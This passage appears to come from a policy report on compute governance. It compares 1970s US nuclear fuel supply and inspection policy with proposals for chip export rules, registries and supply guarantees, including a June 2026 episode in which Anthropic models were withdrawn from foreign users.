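| National rules for data centres | Authority over land, power and companies | Would still apply |

The United States has already tried to apply its law to Chinese chips. In May 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security warned companies worldwide that using Huawei's Ascend chips could break American law, on the grounds that Huawei had probably made them with American technology. That claim is plausible while SMIC makes chips on foreign machines, but it would not hold for chips from a factory that used only Chinese technology.

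The older rules would lose force only as fast as new chips replaced old ones in the world's stock. If China made 60% of new compute and the stock grew by 30% a year, Chinese chips would go from almost none of the total to about two-fifths after four years. If the stock grew 2.5-fold a year, they would be half of it after two years. American conditions would therefore still cover much of the world's compute for a few years, and American officials could offer to keep or drop them in a negotiation.

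The measures in the table that survive are all rules on developers, data centres or sales of AI services. They do not depend on the supply chain, so they are the part of compute governance that a government can start building now, whoever leads in 2035. Satellite images and electricity records would also remain useful, since an Ascend cluster needs at least as much power as an American one, and usually more. But the rules apply only in the territories and markets of the governments that adopt them. Neither the EU nor California could do anything about a model that a Chinese developer trained in China and never sold abroad.

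Beijing would then decide which conditions came with the chips. It could extend its new register of AI technology exports to finished chips, and Huawei could impose conditions on foreign customers through its overseas cloud service. Foreign safety researchers would have no say in these conditions, and they could not count on Beijing to ask for what they want, because China's own rules for generative AI focus heavily on political content.

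China would have trouble with on-chip mechanisms too. Any foreign government that bought Ascend chips could ask Huawei the questions that Beijing asked Nvidia in 2025, and American officials would encourage them to.

Having two suppliers of similar size would be better for buyers but would make it harder to enforce conditions on chip sales. Brazil could avoid American audits by ordering from Huawei, or Chinese audits by ordering from Nvidia. Each supplier would face pressure to ask for less, and safety conditions would hold only where both imposed them. Washington and Beijing would probably find it easier to agree on checks at data centres, which each could carry out with its own equipment, than on mechanisms inside chips the other had made.

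## Guaranteed supply: the lesson of nuclear fuel and proposals for chips

In the 1950s and 1960s the United States enriched nearly all the reactor fuel used outside the communist world, and as a safety condition it required buyers to accept inspections. It then became an unreliable supplier and lost much of the market. Several plans for governing chips copy the nuclear system, so it matters how much damage the unreliability did and whether later promises of guaranteed supply repaired it.

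### Fuel in exchange for inspection

Natural uranium contains less than 1% uranium-235, the form that sustains a chain reaction. Most power reactors need 3–4%, so a plant has to enrich the uranium first. Enrichment plants can also make the much more concentrated uranium used in bombs, and about 15 kilograms of that is enough for one weapon.

The United States had built three enrichment plants for its own weapons. From the mid-1950s it offered long-term fuel supplies to countries that signed an "agreement for cooperation". Buyers promised not to use the material in explosives and accepted inspections, which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) later took over. They also needed American consent to reprocess used fuel, because reprocessing yields plutonium, another bomb material. If a buyer broke the terms, the United States could demand the material back.

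The arrangement also gave buyers little reason to build enrichment plants of their own. GAO, the US Congress's audit agency, agreed in *Evaluation of Selected Features of U.S. Nuclear Non-Proliferation Law and Policy* (1980) that using fuel as leverage had made sense while the United States had a near monopoly. But by 1980 it considered the idea "outdated and unrealistic".

### The order books close

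Until 1973 the American contract was generous. It covered a reactor's needs for up to 30 years, and customers could ask for more fuel at 180 days' notice. The government then stopped offering long-term contracts for nine months, and its new terms were much stricter. Customers had to sign eight years before the first delivery, make an advance payment, and pay for ten years of fixed quantities whether they needed the fuel or not.

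The Arab oil embargo began a few weeks later, and countries rushed to order reactors. The new terms made them book fuel immediately for reactors that would not run until the 1980s. By July 1974 the US government had promised everything its plants could make, and in August it stopped taking orders. Foreign buyers accounted for about a quarter of the reactor capacity under firm contract but more than four-fifths of the capacity still waiting for a contract, according to figures in *Nuclear Fuel Assurance* (Neff and Jacoby, 1979).

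American utilities eventually got standard contracts for all their pending requests. GAO's *Allocation of Uranium Enrichment Services to Fuel Foreign and Domestic Nuclear Reactors* explains that Egypt, Israel and Iran got provisional contracts in June 1974 because President Nixon had promised them fuel. Many other foreign buyers were offered only conditional contracts, which depended on the United States starting to reuse plutonium as reactor fuel. Nixon soon promised to honour these contracts whether or not that happened. Even so, 25 of the 27 holders gave them up, some after finding firm contracts elsewhere.

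Neff and Jacoby think the motives were mostly domestic. The government wanted to hand enrichment over to private companies and needed predictable orders to do so. But foreign reactor makers suspected a scheme to win business for their American competitors. Buyers could not easily tell whether the shortage was the result of bad management or a deliberate commercial tactic.

The order books stayed closed for almost four years. India had tested a nuclear explosive in May 1974, using plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes, and American politicians wanted tighter controls. Export licensing became much slower after a new regulator took over in 1975. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978 set stricter conditions for exports, including inspection of all the buyer's peaceful nuclear work, and required the government to renegotiate existing agreements.

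The act also promised reliable fuel to countries that complied. Foreign officials pointed out that the next Congress could change the terms again. At their request, the government added a clause to its fuel contracts that let customers cancel without charge if the United States imposed new legal conditions on exports.

By then the shortage had disappeared, because countries had cut their reactor plans and other sellers had entered the market. In 1980 the American plants were running at about 40% of capacity. The United States still had contracts for 71% of other countries' enrichment needs in 1979, but it expected that share to fall to 43% by 1990.

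### How much the United States caused

European utilities started buying enrichment from the Soviet Union in 1970. Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands founded their own enrichment company, Urenco, the same year, and France and several partners chartered another, Eurodif, in 1972. All three alternatives existed before the United States stopped taking new enrichment orders. European governments disliked depending on one seller, and their reactor makers were starting to compete with American firms whose government controlled the fuel.

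The closure still helped the new suppliers a great deal, because for almost four years customers could not sign an ordinary American contract. *Federal Uranium Enrichment Program* (1986), a law review article, suggests that the American monopoly was perhaps bound to erode but that American policy sped up the erosion. That seems right. GAO also concluded that the United States had lost much of its leverage before it tightened its safety rules. The evidence therefore counts more against closing the queue and changing the contracts than against asking buyers to accept inspections.

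Brazil is a harder case. It bought its first power reactor from the American company Westinghouse in 1971 and expected to buy the fuel from the US government. In June 1975 it signed an agreement with West Germany for up to eight reactors, an enrichment plant, and a pilot plant for reprocessing. No supplier had promised a developing country so much nuclear technology before. Brazil had also refused to sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which countries without nuclear weapons agree not to acquire them.

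Patti and Spektor (2020), in *We Are Not a Nonproliferation Agency*, write that American difficulty in honouring fuel commitments pushed Brazilian officials to seek more reliable partners. The US ambassador, however, reported in the U.S. State Department's *Telegram 5292 From the Embassy in Brazil to the Department of State* that Brazil had taken its first steps towards the Germans well before the problem of the conditional contracts arose. He could not tell how far officials who already favoured the Germans had exaggerated American unreliability. Brazil also wanted an export industry, great-power status and the option of making a nuclear explosive, and the United States had repeatedly refused to sell it enrichment technology.

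West Germany had its own reasons to sell. *From Bonn with love* (Bandarra, 2021) describes a new chancellor who needed jobs and export orders, and a nuclear industry that needed customers abroad. Brazil wanted Urenco's centrifuges, but the British and Dutch vetoed the sale, so Brazil accepted an unproven German enrichment method called the jet nozzle.

A guaranteed supply of American fuel would probably have removed Brazil's best argument for the deal but not its main motives. Only one of the deal's eight reactors is running today. The Brazilian military also ran a secret weapons programme, which Nuclear Engineering International says Brazil renounced after adopting a new constitution in 1988. Full international inspections began in 1994.

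The loss of the American monopoly weakened the safety regime for a few years but did not destroy it. From 1975 the main nuclear exporters, including West Germany, France and the Soviet Union, met in London to agree on common conditions for exports. The guidelines they published in 1978 were looser than American law but covered far more of the market. The Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Energy Cooperation with Foreign Countries* notes that India, Iran, Israel, North Korea and Pakistan acquired enrichment or reprocessing technology either secretly or before this group formed.

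### A bank for nuclear fuel

Governments have since tried to make fuel supply more certain so that fewer countries want to enrich their own uranium. The 1978 act proposed an international fuel authority, which governments never created. The IAEA opened a more modest version, a fuel bank in Kazakhstan, in 2017 and stocked it two years later. It holds about 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium, enough to fill one large reactor. Donors paid about $150 million for it, a third of it from the investor Warren Buffett.

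A country can buy from the fuel bank at the market price if its normal supply fails for reasons other than a commercial dispute, as long as it accepts full inspections and is in good standing with the IAEA. It does not have to give up enrichment.

No country is known to have drawn on the bank, or to have dropped a plan to enrich because of it. One reason is that the risk it insures against was already small. Neff and Jacoby calculated in 1979 that most countries with large nuclear programmes could keep their reactors going for three to six years if uranium deliveries stopped, because fuel takes so long to make and utilities hold large stocks. Buyers worried much more about whether they could sign contracts for the next decade. In 1974, even after the United States had signed some extra contracts, customers were still waiting for firm contracts to fuel the equivalent of about 44 large reactors,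 most of them abroad. The bank could supply only one reactor of that size.

The bank also cannot satisfy a government that wants enrichment for prestige or for weapons. Iran kept enriching after the bank opened. Its officials have often cited Eurodif, in which Iran bought a share in the 1970s, because Iran received no enriched uranium from it after the 1979 revolution. The United Arab Emirates gave up enrichment in a 2009 agreement with the United States, but in return it got access to American nuclear technology, which was worth much more than an emergency supply.

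Competition between sellers has probably reassured buyers more than the fuel bank has. By 1980, a country that distrusted the United States could buy from Urenco, Eurodif or the Soviet Union. GAO even saw an advantage in this, because having several sellers made it harder for a country to argue that it needed its own enrichment plant.

### Two models withdrawn in June 2026

Buyers of American AI got their own reason to worry about supply in June 2026. On 12 June the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to provide its two most advanced models, Mythos and Fable, to any foreign person, including those in the United States. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones quickly enough, so it switched the models off for everyone. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes how businesses and government offices in allied countries lost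 access without warning. Some companies had to stop in the middle of their work.

The government had reportedly learned of a way to bypass the models' safeguards and use the models to find and exploit unknown software flaws. On 26 June it exempted some trusted partners from the licence requirement for the more specialised model. Foreign users regained access to the more widely available model on 1 July, with tighter safeguards.

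The disruption lasted under three weeks, and its purpose seems to have been safety. But it resembled the worst features of American nuclear fuel policy in the 1970s. The government changed the terms for existing customers overnight, published no criteria, and at first made no exception for allies. It acted through a letter to a single company, as it did when it stopped sales of the H20 in April 2025, so it could send a similar letter to any other developer or chipmaker.

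President Macron of France warned that European governments could not build on models that might be switched off overnight. Woodward and Rogoyski describe a scramble for other suppliers after the order and expect repeated coercion to speed it up. A few weeks of reaction is weak evidence of what buyers will do over ten years, but satellite navigation offers a longer record. The United States used to degrade the civilian GPS signal. It stopped in 2000 but kept the ability to deny the service in a crisis, and Europe built its own system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance with the United States.

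Europe would find it far harder to build an alternative supply of advanced chips than it did to build Galileo, its alternative to GPS. Urenco needed about a decade to become a real alternative in enrichment, but nobody outside Taiwan has matched TSMC's output of advanced chips, and China is still years behind despite a huge effort. So the United States could treat its chip customers badly for much longer than it could its fuel customers before they found another supplier. Chip buyers would therefore gain more from a supply guarantee, but the United States would feel less pressure to offer one.

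### Why a guarantee is harder for chips

A supplier can promise a reactor enough fuel because the amount it needs is known, but no fixed number of chips is enough for a developer trying to keep up with its rivals. If the world's stock of compute keeps growing 2.5-fold a year, the share provided by a guaranteed 100,000 H100-equivalents will fall to about a sixth of its current level in two years.

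Chips are also less suited to banking than uranium, which can be stored for decades. A chip in a warehouse earns nothing while newer chips overtake it. At the late-2025 rental price of about $4 an hour, an H200 in constant use would bring in about $35,000 a year before running costs, more than its purchase price. A sensible chip bank would therefore rent out its chips and keep the right to take them back when a member lost its supply.

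Inspectors can tell reactor fuel from bomb material by measuring how enriched it is, but they have no such test for chips, because the same processor can serve a hospital or train a dangerous model. They would need to know what customers were running, which governments and companies would find much more intrusive than uranium measurements.

The supplier's aims also differ. The United States was happy for Brazil to have nuclear power stations, which an American company was selling, and objected only to the bomb. With AI, many American officials object to a rival having the capability at all, so inspections would not satisfy them.

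### An agreement among chip producers

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes two institutions. An International AI Agency would certify that a country properly regulates its largest AI training runs, and a Secure Chips Agreement would bar exports of advanced chips to any country without a certificate. Belfield would start with a registry that gives every chip a unique number, then add audits of who holds the chips and, later, controls built into the chips.

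Importing countries would give up some freedom over their own AI industries and let outsiders check their rules. Producers would give up sales to uncertified countries and some discretion, since an international body would decide who qualified. The United States might agree because the system would spread the burden of its current controls and make them look less like a trade weapon. Agreements among producers are also easier to enforce when there are few of them, and Belfield counts only one to three manufacturers for many steps in the AI supply chain, compared with between 6 and 59 for each type of nuclear equipment that exporters control.

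The rule could fail when applied to the leading power, the United States. The country has had no binding federal rules on large training runs since President Trump revoked the 2023 reporting order, so it might not earn a certificate. Because it imports most of its AI chips from Taiwan, a strict agreement would then require Taiwan to stop shipping to Nvidia's American customers, which no Taiwanese government would do. The likely result is an exemption for the United States, similar to the one in the NPT that lets five countries keep nuclear weapons, an exemption other countries have resented for more than fifty years.

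The other problem is that if China stayed outside the agreement, uncertified countries could buy from Huawei once it had chips to spare. West Germany was a similar alternative supplier for Brazil's nuclear program, and the exporters could prevent such sales only by bringing the new seller into their group.

Belfield assumes that progress in AI will keep depending on ever larger amounts of compute, and says the plan would be much less attractive otherwise. Many of Anthropic's 2026 models took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, so the plan would need a way to lower its thresholds quickly.

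### A global compute regime

In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) propose a "Compute Pause Button" that would let governments halt dangerous training runs. It combines limits built into chips with a worldwide registry of chips and their owners, export controls, and caps on how many chips factories may make. They argue that if the technical limits, the tracking or the legal rules were left out, the rest would probably collapse.

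This would require much more of producers than Belfield's proposal. Nvidia, TSMC and the memory makers might have to make fewer chips than they could sell, and owners would lose the use of chips they had paid for. The leading producer's government would agree only if it feared advanced AI more than losing its lead. It would then be well placed to go first, because it could impose the production caps on its own companies.

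The regime would offer other countries safety but no extra chips. This makes it weaker than the nuclear bargain, which promised help with nuclear power. A poor country with a few thousand chips might see it as a rule that keeps every country in its current position. Al Ramiah and colleagues draw partly on vaccine coordination during the pandemic, a discouraging example because India held back vaccine exports when its own need was greatest.

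A pause would also need every large producer to take part from the start. If China joined a registry but Chinese factories didn't report some of their output, the other members would cap their production for nothing. Inspectors would have to be inside SMIC's and TSMC's plants before anyone cut output, so tracking would have to start years before the caps.

### Guaranteed access for inspected states

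Belfield's rule would stop uncertified countries from importing chips, but it would not by itself stop a producer from refusing to supply certified countries. Under a supply guarantee, a country that accepted inspections could buy an agreed share of each year's output, and the supplier state would have to give notice and pay compensation if it cut the supply. The buyer would promise to keep its chips from reaching embargoed countries.

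Guaranteeing a share of output works better than guaranteeing a fixed number of chips because the share grows with the market. One per cent of Nvidia's 2026 output would be about 230,000 H100-equivalents. If ten countries each had such a guarantee and used it in full, they would take a tenth of Nvidia's output, or about five weeks of production. Some of them would have bought many of those chips anyway, so American buyers would lose fewer chips than that.

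The United States might accept this to keep the ten countries from turning to Huawei and to learn from inspections where the chips were. It would give up the ability to threaten those countries on short notice, but by the estimates given earlier, it had little wish to cut off neutral states anyway.

The guarantee would most likely fail in a shortage, when buyers would need it most. American developers would object to chips going to Brazil while they waited. A president could declare an emergency to override the guarantee, or a later administration could abandon it, as happened with the AI Diffusion Rule.

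Congress could strengthen the supply guarantee by writing it into law, as it did for food sales after the 1980 grain embargo. Farmers backed that law, and a chip guarantee would need equally persistent supporters, most obviously Nvidia. Buyers could also ask for the clause that nuclear fuel customers won in the 1970s, which would let them cancel orders without penalty if the supplier's government changed the terms. They would not get the chips, but they could use the money to buy elsewhere.

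### What states that make no chips can do

Only a handful of countries can expect a veto over any part of the chip supply chain, and the rest can reduce their exposure but not end it. Woodward and Rogoyski think most countries cannot afford to train leading models themselves, since the cost rises by a factor of 2 to 3.5 each year. They recommend that these countries negotiate guarantees of access, run models on domestic computers, keep open-weight models (which anyone can download) as a fallback, and pool resources with neighbours.

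Running a downloaded model on chips that a country owns is probably the best protection available now. Neither Anthropic nor the US Commerce Department can switch off such a model, and the chips keep working if sales stop. Downloadable models are weaker than the best American models, but they are usable. In July 2026 British and American government testers gave Kimi K3, an open-weight Chinese model, a simulated break-in to a corporate network. It completed the task once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models succeeded six or seven times. But the Chinese government could stop companies from releasing the next generation of models abroad, and a country that relies on them still has to buy chips from someone.

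Pooling can also give buyers better terms, as Canada's uranium embargo of 1977 showed. Canada stopped shipments to Japan and the European Community because it wanted a veto over what buyers did with its uranium. Japan negotiated alone and accepted Canadian approval of the safeguards on reprocessing, enrichment and resale. The Europeans insisted on negotiating as a bloc. They accepted more international inspection but agreed, for the time being, only to consult Canada about the rest. Canada gave way partly because the embargo was holding up more than $300 million in contracts. A group of chip buyers would therefore have the most bargaining power when chips are in oversupply.
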